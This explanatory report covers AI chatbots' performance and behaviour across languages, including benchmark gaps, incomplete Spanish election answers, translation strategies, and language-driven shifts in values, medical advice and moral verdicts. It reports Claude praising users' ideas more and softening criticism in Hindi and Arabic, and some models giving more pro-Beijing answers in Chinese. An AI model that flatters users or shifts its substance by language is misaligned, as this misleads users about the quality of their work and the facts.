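Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and its competitors'. This conflict of interest is less of a concern than usual because Anthropic's models did worse than Google's and OpenAI's. The general pattern also matches the results of *The Masked Advantage* on questions that didn't depend on culture.

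The gap has probably narrowed since May. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the same 42 languages, up from 90.4% for Opus 4.8. The system card gives no scores for individual languages on this test, but it says that output quality varies by language. One language could still score far below the average, since 41 languages at 95% and one at 53% would average 94%.

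The gap is far wider in small models that people can run on their own computers. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with the same passages and questions in every language. Both models scored about 80% in a group of high-resource languages that included English. They averaged about 45% in Urdu and Yoruba, compared with 25% for guessing.

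### Election questions in Spanish

Multiple-choice tests leave out much of what people use chatbots for. When a voter asks how to register, the chatbot has to produce the deadline and the list of accepted documents itself, rather than choose from four options.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models with 20 questions about each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish. The study, done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, collected all 2,400 answers in June 2026 with web search available. Fifteen of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim.

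For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote reference answers from official sources. An AI model then flagged possible errors, and seven analysts classified each answer. An answer with the right basic facts still counted as incomplete if a voter who followed it could have their ballot rejected or miss a deadline.

| Complete and correct answers | In English, % | Points lost in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
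| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84 | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64 | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 23 |

Every model did worse in Spanish, and a good score in English did not guarantee a good one in Spanish. Gemini scored close to GPT-5.5 in English but dropped about three times as many points in Spanish. The differences between models are rough estimates, because de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once and models can answer the same question differently each time. The overall drop of 16 points is more reliable because it is based on 900 answers in each language.

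About 64% of that drop came from incomplete answers. For example, the models left out a deadline or didn't mention that a voter without the required identification could still cast a provisional ballot. The share of inaccurate or outdated answers also rose from 12% to 18%. The models did especially badly when asked in Spanish whether people in a given state could vote by mail. Only 42% of those answers were complete and correct, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Length doesn't seem to explain the omissions, because the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones.

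Spanish has plenty of training text, and the models in Anthropic's table lost an average of only a point or two in its group of languages. The election gap may be so much larger because a multiple-choice test only requires a model to pick the right answer from a list, so it can't show what the model would leave out when writing its own. The election questions also concerned rules that had changed recently or were under dispute in court, so a model often had to find current information to answer them well.

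Part of the gap between English and Spanish answers may arise because models search less often when asked in Spanish. When answers to ordinary questions cited no source, only a third were complete, and in Spanish less than a tenth were. On the questions with false claims, about one in six Spanish answers cited no source, compared with 3% of English ones. If the same was true of the ordinary questions, about 64% of the Spanish answers that cited sources were complete, and answers without sources account for roughly half of the gap. This calculation is rough, and the models may have skipped the search on questions they would have answered badly anyway.

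Safeguards don't necessarily hold equally well across languages, but these models rejected false claims about as often in Spanish (89%) as in English (91%).

The results have several other limits. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and past controversies, which probably lowered the scores in both languages. They also reached five of the six models through the interfaces that software developers use, so the apps that voters use might give different answers. Finally, the analysts had to judge what counted as incomplete, and they could have marked one language more strictly. To check for this, they reviewed 300 answers a second time, from questions where the English and Spanish marks differed most.

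An omission in medical advice could do at least as much harm. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scores 66.7% on HealthBench, which grades answers in 5,000 patient conversations against expert-written criteria. That single figure covers all the conversations, so it doesn't show whether someone who describes their symptoms in Spanish or Igbo gets equally good advice.

### How much of the gap is reversion?

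The share of answers given in the wrong language limits how much of an accuracy gap they can explain. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 80% in Portuguese, and that 99% of its answers to the Portuguese questions are in Portuguese. Only one in 100 Portuguese questions gets an answer in the wrong language, so those answers can explain at most one point of the ten-point gap.

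At worst, that answer was correct in substance and a grader rejected it only because it was in English. Accepting it would raise the Portuguese score from 80% to 81%. The other nine points of the gap must have a different cause. In general, if $w$ is the share of answers in the wrong language and $A$ is accuracy, then

$$\text{share of the gap due to wrong-language answers} \;\le\; \frac{w}{A_{\text{English}} - A_{\text{other}}}$$

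Here that is 1/10. The true share is usually smaller, because some wrong-language answers would have been incorrect in any language and some graders accept a correct answer in English.

The limit is only useful when $w$ is small. It rules out nothing for Llama 3 8B's Hindi summaries, because nearly all of them were in the wrong language when the prompt didn't specify one. When $w$ is large, much of an apparent accuracy gap can consist of correct answers marked incorrect, as happened with Llama 3.1 8B's answers in Devanagari.

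The leading commercial models answered in the user's language about 99% of the time even in 2024, so wrong-language answers could explain at most about one of the 16 points lost on the election questions. They probably explain less, because the analysts marked answers for accuracy and completeness and had no category for the wrong language. A complete answer in English would presumably have counted as complete. Global MMLU is multiple choice, so a model shouldn't lose points there for answering in English.

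This calculation covers only the response language. Models often do better on hard mathematics when they revert to English in their reasoning traces, so that kind of reversion probably narrows the gap. An internal language that leans towards English could widen it by bringing American assumptions into questions about other countries. This happened briefly in Llama 2's middle layers with the question about the Japanese school year. Nobody can yet estimate how many errors arise this way.

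### Facts that a model knows in one language only

A model can answer a factual question correctly in Korean but get it wrong in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested this with 3,871 factual multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic datasets. Four models answered each question in its original language and in a machine translation into English.

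| Accuracy, % | Chinese original | English version | Korean original | English version | Arabic original | English version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7 | 52.8 | 69.6 | 62.1 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7 | 61.2 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 77.5 |

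Models scored higher in the original language than in English in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and Gemini scored more than ten points higher in Chinese and Korean. So on these questions, people who write in English usually get less reliable answers. Reverting to English can't explain such large differences, because at least 97% of the answers were in the language of the question.

Kang and Kim conclude that what a model can recall depends on the language of the question. If a model learned the date of a Korean holiday from Korean web pages, it may not recall the date when asked in English. This is compatible with the evidence that models use concepts shared by several languages. Schut and colleagues' blending experiment, for example, used only facts that the model already knew in both languages. A model can have a single concept of "holiday" and still link a particular holiday to its date only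 when the question is in Korean.

Translation errors are another possible cause. Google's software translated the questions, and a mistranslated name or custom makes a question harder regardless of what the model knows. Translation can also remove a clue about the country. A question in Korean about the voting age is probably about South Korea, but in English it could be about almost any country, and a model may assume the United States.

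Kang and Kim also varied the language in which they told the models to think. When they added "Think in English" to questions in the original languages, accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, by about one point on average. Accuracy also fell in all 12 when they told the models to think in English but answer in the original language. When they used the English versions of the questions and told the models to think in Chinese, Korean or Arabic and answer in English, accuracy rose in every comparison, by 1.3 points on average.

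The effect is consistent but small. Asking Gemini to think in Korean raised its accuracy on the English versions of the Korean questions from 67.6% to 69.3%, still far below the 78.1% it scored on the originals. It is also unclear whether the models did think in a different language, because they were ordinary chat models with no separate reasoning trace to inspect, and models often ignore such requests. "Think in Korean" may have helped simply by hinting that the question was about Korea. Researchers could check this by naming the country in the English version instead. If that helped as much, the thinking language probably wasn't the reason.

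Reasoning in English helps models with hard mathematics but not with a question about Korean history, because answering that takes few steps and depends on whether the model recalls the answer.

### When translating into English first helps

If a model works best in English, one remedy is to translate the question into English, let the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This avoids the model's weaknesses in the other language, but either translation can introduce an error.

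*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared translation with other approaches, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Both models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison still shows how translation helps. The table gives results on grade-school mathematics problems, and the low-resource languages are Swahili, Thai, Bengali and Telugu.

| Accuracy, % | GPT-3.5, high-resource | GPT-3.5, low-resource | Llama 2, high-resource | Llama 2, low-resource |
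|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the question's language | 65.1 | 27.1 | 35.5 | 5.6 |
| Reasoning in English | 70.5 | 47.1 | 45.6 | 7.0 |
| Question translated by NLLB, an open model | 65.6 | 54.1 | 46.5 | 39.7 |
| Question translated by Google | 74.7 | 72.7 | 55.5 | 50.0 |

Llama 2 solved almost none of the problems in low-resource languages, and telling it to reason in English hardly helped. When Google translated the problems into English, it solved half of them, so its difficulty was evidently in understanding the questions rather than doing the mathematics. Both the instruction and the translation helped GPT-3.5, which seems to have had some trouble with understanding and some with reasoning.

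Not every gain came from better understanding. In one Chinese problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, the model correctly calculated that she had nine eggs left to sell at $2 each, but then gave her earnings as $11. Given the same problem in English, it gave the right answer, $18.

Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the translation. For GPT-3.5, replacing Google's translation with NLLB's lowered accuracy in the low-resource languages by almost 19 points. In the high-resource languages, using NLLB was little better than leaving the question untranslated. Translation software also tends to be worst in the languages whose speakers would benefit from it most.

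### When it harms

Some questions lose their meaning in translation. Liu and colleagues cite a Swahili exam question that asks students to complete a proverb. Translated into English, it became "An open hand is for generosity while ____ is for kindness", with "long dragon" and "smallpox" among the options. Even someone who knew Swahili proverbs well could not work out the answer from the translation.

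Liu and colleagues also collected up to 100 real requests to ChatGPT in each of ten languages. The models answered each request twice, once directly and once through translation, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. For GPT-3.5, the direct answer won more often in Chinese (45% to 25%), while translation won more often in Vietnamese (41% to 17%). For Llama 2, which was trained almost entirely on English, translation won more often in all ten languages. Translation therefore seems to help less as a model gets better at the user's language, at least with everyday requests.

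Results from more recent work on small models are similar, though some are puzzling. Mitra and Agrawal gave their two models the Belebele questions in the original language, in English, or in both at once.

| Accuracy on Belebele, % | Original language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, high-resource | 80.3 | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mid-resource | 66.3 | 86.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, low-resource | 46.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
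| Llama 3.1 8B, high-resource | 81.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mid-resource | 68.9 | 65.2 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, low-resource | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 |

Giving Qwen English text nearly removed the gap between languages. Giving it both the English and the original text helped less in mid- and low-resource languages, an effect Mitra and Agrawal describe as interference between the two versions.

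The Llama results are hard to believe. Belebele has the same questions in every language, so a model that reads English well should do equally well on text translated into English, whether the original was in French or Yoruba. Qwen's scores fit that expectation, but Llama's fall from 82% to 44%. Mitra and Agrawal take this as evidence that models respond differently to translation, but a problem in the set-up seems at least as likely.

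Translating only the question into English wasn't enough, because the model then had to match it with a passage in Yoruba. Translating the whole prompt into English corrected more misunderstandings. People create the same mismatch when they paste a document in another language into a chatbot and ask about it in English.

On a harder test that draws on specialist knowledge, giving Qwen both versions worked best. In the low-resource languages, its accuracy was 28.6% with the original text, 35.9% with English and 44.6% with both. But the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Mitra and Agrawal measured this with expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups $S_b$ by how confident the model was and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

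$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

If a model is 80% confident on average in a group of answers but only 70% of them are correct, that group adds 10 points to the error, weighted by its share of all $N$ answers. Qwen's error rose from 12.8 points with the original text to 17.6 with both versions. This matters for systems that use the model's confidence to decide when to warn the user or ask a person to check.

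Mitra and Agrawal therefore propose translating selectively. Their method first runs the question in the original language and adds the English version only when signals from the model's layers suggest that the first answer is unreliable. But it makes no exception for questions about local culture, which a model can get wrong with confidence.

With the strongest models, most people now have little to gain from translating their questions into English first. Even a perfect translation would presumably raise a French speaker's exam results with Opus 4.8 by only a point or two, to the model's English level, and it could lower results on questions about France. An Igbo speaker using Sonnet 4.6 could gain up to 20 points on the same exam questions, but only with a translator that handles Igbo much better than the model does.

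## Do a model's values and manner carry over from English?

A model's values and manner carry over from English only partly. Chatbots change their manner, and sometimes their advice, when the user changes language. Claude is warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English, and ChatGPT-4o recommended therapy less strongly in Chinese. But an answer that differs from the English one doesn't necessarily match what speakers of the other language think. A model could move a little towards Chinese attitudes and still be much closer to American ones.

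If English is the default for values as well as for language, a model forms one outlook, mostly from English text, and expresses it in whatever language the user writes. Gareth Barkin argues for something like this, saying that chatbots keep an American outlook in other languages. If this is right, answers should differ between languages only in wording. Alternatively, a model may learn attitudes along with words, so that it picks up Chinese attitudes from Chinese text and Arabic attitudes from Arabic text. Its answers should then also differ in substance, leaning in each language toward the attitudes found in that language's texts.

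### Claude's values in 20 languages

Most studies of this question use questionnaires or invented scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, uses real conversations.

An earlier Anthropic study listed 3,307 values that Claude expresses, such as encouragement and accuracy. The researchers grouped those with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which someone gave Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

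Some values tend to occur together. For example, a warm response is often also encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous. The researchers used a statistical technique called dimensionality reduction to find these patterns and compress the 339 labels into four axes.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Leans to the first end in | Leans to the second end in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
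| Deference vs. caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Warmth vs. rigour | positive framing, encouragement | accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth vs. brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candour vs. execution | honesty, transparency | results, optimisation | Dutch | Indonesian |

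The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Without those controls, Claude might look warm in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked for more emotional support or wrote more warmly themselves.

Claude's responses differed most between languages on warmth versus rigour and on candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humour and praised the user's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

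The result suggests that Claude's character varies with the language it is used in. It doesn't show that Claude learned warmth from Hindi texts, because Anthropic doesn't know the cause. One possibility Anthropic raises is that training Claude to express consistent values works better in languages with more data. If so, English speakers get something close to the intended character, and some of the extra warmth in other languages may be a sign of weaker training. Another possibility is that professional writing makes up more of the data in some languages than in others.

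The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values, compared with the roughly 1.2% (4/339) that any four axes would capture if the values were unrelated and all varied equally. But the other 85% is left out, so Claude could score the same in two languages on all four axes and still differ in, say, how often it appeals to family duty.

An average lean also says little about any one conversation. Anthropic's figures for its models give a sense of scale. Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations and Opus 4.6 towards rigour by 0.10, a gap $d$ of 0.27. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, the chance that a random Sonnet conversation is warmer than a random Opus one is

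$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.19) \approx 0.58$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who compared one conversation from each model would find Opus the warmer of the two about 42% of the time.

Another concern is that Claude did the labelling. If it counts the courtesies of ordinary Arabic as warmth, Arabic will score as warm even where an Arabic speaker would notice nothing unusual. Anthropic compared Claude in Arabic with Claude in other languages, and tested no other company's models. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026), an article on the study in The Week, gets this wrong in its summary, which says that Claude in Arabic showed greater warmth "than other language models".

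### Personality tests in English, Chinese and French

Other developers' models also change with the language, at least on questionnaires. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* described a study in Royal Society Open Science by researchers at a Chinese university. They gave five chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat) the English and Chinese versions of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard 60-question test of personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, also took the test in French. Each chatbot took each version 30 times, and the researchers concluded that language alone can considerably change which traits the answers reflect.

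Repeating the test 30 times reduces random variation, but it can't correct for a question that means something slightly different in Chinese, because all 30 runs use the same wording. More basically, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personality Without Persons?* that psychologists developed and validated these questionnaires for humans, and that it remains unclear whether they apply to language models at all. For example, a chatbot can agree with "I am outgoing", but it has no social life for that answer to describe. Anthropic's study is stronger on this point because it looks at what Claude did with real requests.

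*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tested newer models on a wider set of questionnaires. On average, switching from English to Chinese raised their scores for loyalty, authority, purity, dominance and extraversion, and lowered them for fairness, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. The switch could raise one score and lower another within a single model, so Chinese didn't simply make the models agree more with everything. GPT-5.4 changed least, while DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and two Gemini 2.5 models changed more. This is weak evidence that the best models are becoming more consistent, because it rests on one model and the paper treats its group comparisons as exploratory.

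The higher scores for loyalty and authority resemble an earlier result by Jackson Lu and Lu Doris Zhang, published in Nature Human Behaviour. Çelebi (2025) explains in *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts* that Lu and Zhang tested OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE, and that the answers emphasised autonomy and formal logic in English and social harmony in Chinese. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the Chinese answers as more attentive to relationships and context. Both the American and the Chinese model shifted, which suggests that the language matters regardless of who built the model. The lower agreeableness scores in the psychometric study are hard to reconcile with this pattern, though, since one would expect a model whose answers emphasise harmony to score as more agreeable in Chinese.

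### When the advice changes too

Differences in medical advice could affect users even if differences in personality scores never do. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4o read about a friend with signs of depression. The researchers independently varied the language of the key message (English or Chinese) and whether it concerned native Chinese speakers living in China or native English speakers living in the United States. All the people described were bilingual. ChatGPT rated how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist.

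| Average rating by ChatGPT-4o | Message in English | Message in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| Likelihood of recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |

The symptoms were the same, and ChatGPT judged them almost equally severe, but it recommended therapy less strongly in Chinese. A measure called partial eta squared expresses the size of such an effect as a share of the variation left after removing the other effects:

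$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Each $SS$ is a sum of squares, which measures variation. The value for language was 0.35 for the therapy recommendation and 0.04 for the severity rating. The country had no significant effect on the recommendation. It did affect the severity rating, but ChatGPT rated the friend as slightly *more* depressed in the Chinese setting (68.6 against 66.3).

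The language of the message affected the advice itself, not just its tone, even though the message also said where the people lived. A Chinese speaker in Boston might get weaker encouragement to seek help than an English-speaking neighbour with the same symptoms. The effect size is large partly because a chatbot's repeated answers vary little. The same nine-point difference would produce a smaller effect size among human doctors, whose opinions vary more.

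*ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, reports a study at the university which found that ChatGPT's personality test results changed with the language, and also between English speakers from different countries. ChatGPT adopted stereotypes of each country even though the language stayed the same. Some apparent effects of language may therefore come from what the model infers about the writer. Anthropic's controls didn't rule this out, and the company lists geographic region among the factors still to study.

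### Answers about China

Politics is a harder test of the idea that models learn each language's attitudes, because governments influence what people can publish. A 2026 study in Nature compared chatbots' answers about China in Chinese and English. Major chatbots gave more favourable answers about Beijing's leadership when asked in Chinese, according to Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*. American models were among those with a measurable pro-Beijing bias, which the article links to training data that carries the Communist Party's narratives.

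If that explanation is right, these models picked up an outlook from Chinese text, in line with the second expectation. But Chinese speakers don't necessarily share that outlook. Censored text contains little from people who criticise the government only in private, and many people who write in Chinese live in Taiwan, Singapore or elsewhere. A model can therefore express views that these users don't hold, even if it doesn't impose American ones.

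The developer matters as well as the language. One group of researchers had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then asked each model to rate how positively its own description portrayed the person on a five-point scale. Asking for a description first is a sensible precaution, since models can refuse or evade a direct request for an opinion. PsyPost reported the main conclusion under the headline *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

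Chinese models don't always give pro-China answers, however. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages, and scored the answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean", which includes agreeing with official narratives and favouring government authority. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and called the violations extensively documented. Neither the developer's nationality nor the language is enough on its own to predict a model's answer.

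### The language of the question or of the reasoning?

When a model gives different moral verdicts in English and Chinese, the cause could be the language of the problem or the language the model reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test of moral judgement. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

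Nine reasoning models judged each story in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. Let $Y(s, r)$ be the share of people whom a model judged to be in the wrong when the story was in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$. The effect of the reasoning language is then the average of two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{|Y(\text{en}, \text{zh}) - Y(\text{en}, \text{en})| + |Y(\text{zh}, \text{zh}) - Y(\text{zh}, \text{en})|}{2}$$

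The effect of the story's language is the same calculation with the roles reversed.

| Average change in the share judged wrong, percentage points | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the language of the story | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Changing the language of the reasoning | 7.2 | 6.9 |

On average, the reasoning language had about twice the effect, and models were generally more lenient when they worked in Chinese. But models differed widely. Ernie's verdicts moved by more than 20 points when its reasoning language changed, while Claude Sonnet 4's moved by less than three for either change.

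Li and colleagues call the reasoning language the dominant factor, but by their own count, changing the story's language reversed more individual verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas than changing the reasoning language did in seven of the nine models. Both results can be true if the reversals caused by the story's language mostly cancel out. Suppose translating 100 stories changes ten verdicts from guilty to innocent and eight from innocent to guilty. That makes 18 reversals but a net change of only two points. If reasoning in Chinese changes 12 verdicts to innocent and four to guilty, there are only 16 reversals but a net change of eight points. So the reasoning language seems to affect how harsh a model is overall, while the story's language seems to affect whom it blames in each story at least as much as the reasoning language does.

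There are other reasons not to attribute the whole effect to language. The instruction to reason in Chinese told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which could prompt it to role-play. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. Chinese reasoning traces were also about a quarter as long as English ones, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts, so the models may have been more lenient partly because they deliberated less. Some models also didn't reason in the requested language. When the dilemmas were in Chinese, compliance with the request to reason in English ranged from 0% to 97% and was lowest among Chinese models. On those dilemmas, the ratio fell from about 2 to 1.6 when the comparison included only models that mostly complied.

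Despite those doubts, the experiment suggests how English could influence a model's values even when the answer is in another language. Many models reason in English when the question is in another language, and two that Li and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, couldn't reason in Chinese even when told to. A Chinese speaker who asks such a model about a family quarrel gets a verdict in Chinese that the model worked out in English. If the pattern in the other nine models holds, such verdicts will on average be somewhat harsher than ones worked out in Chinese.

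### Different severity, similar priorities

Li and colleagues also asked whether the models cared about different things in the two languages. They scored each story for how much it involved considerations such as harm, equality, loyalty and authority, then estimated how each one affected the chance $P$ of a guilty verdict:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d\, x_d$$

In this equation, $x_d$ is the story's score on consideration $d$, and $\beta_d$ is the weight the model gives it. The constant $\beta_0$ measures how severe the model is in general. Across the language conditions, the constant shifted but the ranking of the weights stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. The models mostly applied the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

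This is some of the better evidence that an outlook carries over from one language to another. It seems partly at odds with examples like the paternity test, where the researchers found that the English reasoning stressed equality and the Chinese reasoning loyalty. But the ranking covers all the stories, so it is a better guide to the models' general behaviour than an example chosen for its contrast. It doesn't show that the shared priorities are American, though, since most people in both countries presumably put avoiding harm near the top.

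To show that, researchers would need to know how people in each country answer the same questions. If $h$ is the average human answer and $m$ the model's, the share of the human difference that the model reproduces is

$$\frac{m_{\text{zh}} - m_{\text{en}}}{h_{\text{zh}} - h_{\text{en}}}$$

ChatGPT's therapy ratings, 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, can't show how closely it follows the cultural difference unless we know how people in each country would answer. If, for illustration, Americans averaged 80 and people in China 50, ChatGPT would have covered 9 of the 30 points between them. A study that compared only the two languages would report a clear cultural shift, while Barkin could fairly reply that the Chinese answer was still mostly American. If the human averages differed by nine points instead, ChatGPT's shift would match that difference exactly.

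The moral dilemmas do come with human verdicts, which give the second expectation little support. On the Chinese dilemmas, the models judged 29.7% of people to be in the wrong, compared with 50% in the human answers. Most models became more lenient when they read and reasoned in Chinese, which moved them further from the Chinese verdicts. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues converted those verdicts from a multiple-choice test. The models were also more lenient than the Reddit users, so part of the gap is probably a general reluctance to tell people they behaved badly.

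### What ought to vary?

A model's manner can reasonably differ between languages. A reply that seems friendly in English may seem curt in Arabic, so a model that used identical phrasing everywhere would not be equally polite everywhere. *AI Personality Study* raises the risks of both leaving such variation alone and correcting it. If the variation comes from limited training data, people who learn from a chatbot in a low-resource language may pick up habits of speech that nobody chose. But correcting it could impose English standards of tone on everyone.

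OpenAI says localisation may change a model's language or tone but not the substance of facts. This rule is workable for many of the questions about China. Whether an event took place doesn't depend on the language of the question, so a model that acknowledges the event in English but not in Chinese breaks the rule, no matter how many Chinese texts omit the event.

The rule is less useful for advice and judgement, since a decision such as whether to recommend a therapist is neither a fact nor a matter of tone. A model could reasonably consider how a family would react or whether affordable therapy exists nearby, but those depend on the person's circumstances, and ChatGPT's recommendation changed with the language even when the message named the country. Moral verdicts are harder still, because people who think there is a right answer about the paternity test will want the same verdict in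 both languages, while those who think it depends on a family's customs may not. Even then, the model should rely on what the user says about the family's customs, since a Chinese speaker may have grown up in Toronto.

Tone can also affect how users understand the substance. In Anthropic's business-plan example, Claude might list the same weaknesses in Hindi and Russian, but a user who reads three compliments first may decide the weaknesses are minor. Claude's constitution calls for warmth, caution and honesty without specifying how they should vary between languages. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know what variation people want, and that deciding would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers. Those speakers will disagree among themselves. A Hindi speaker who prefers blunt criticism can ask for it, but probably won't unless they know that Claude tends to be blunter in Russian.
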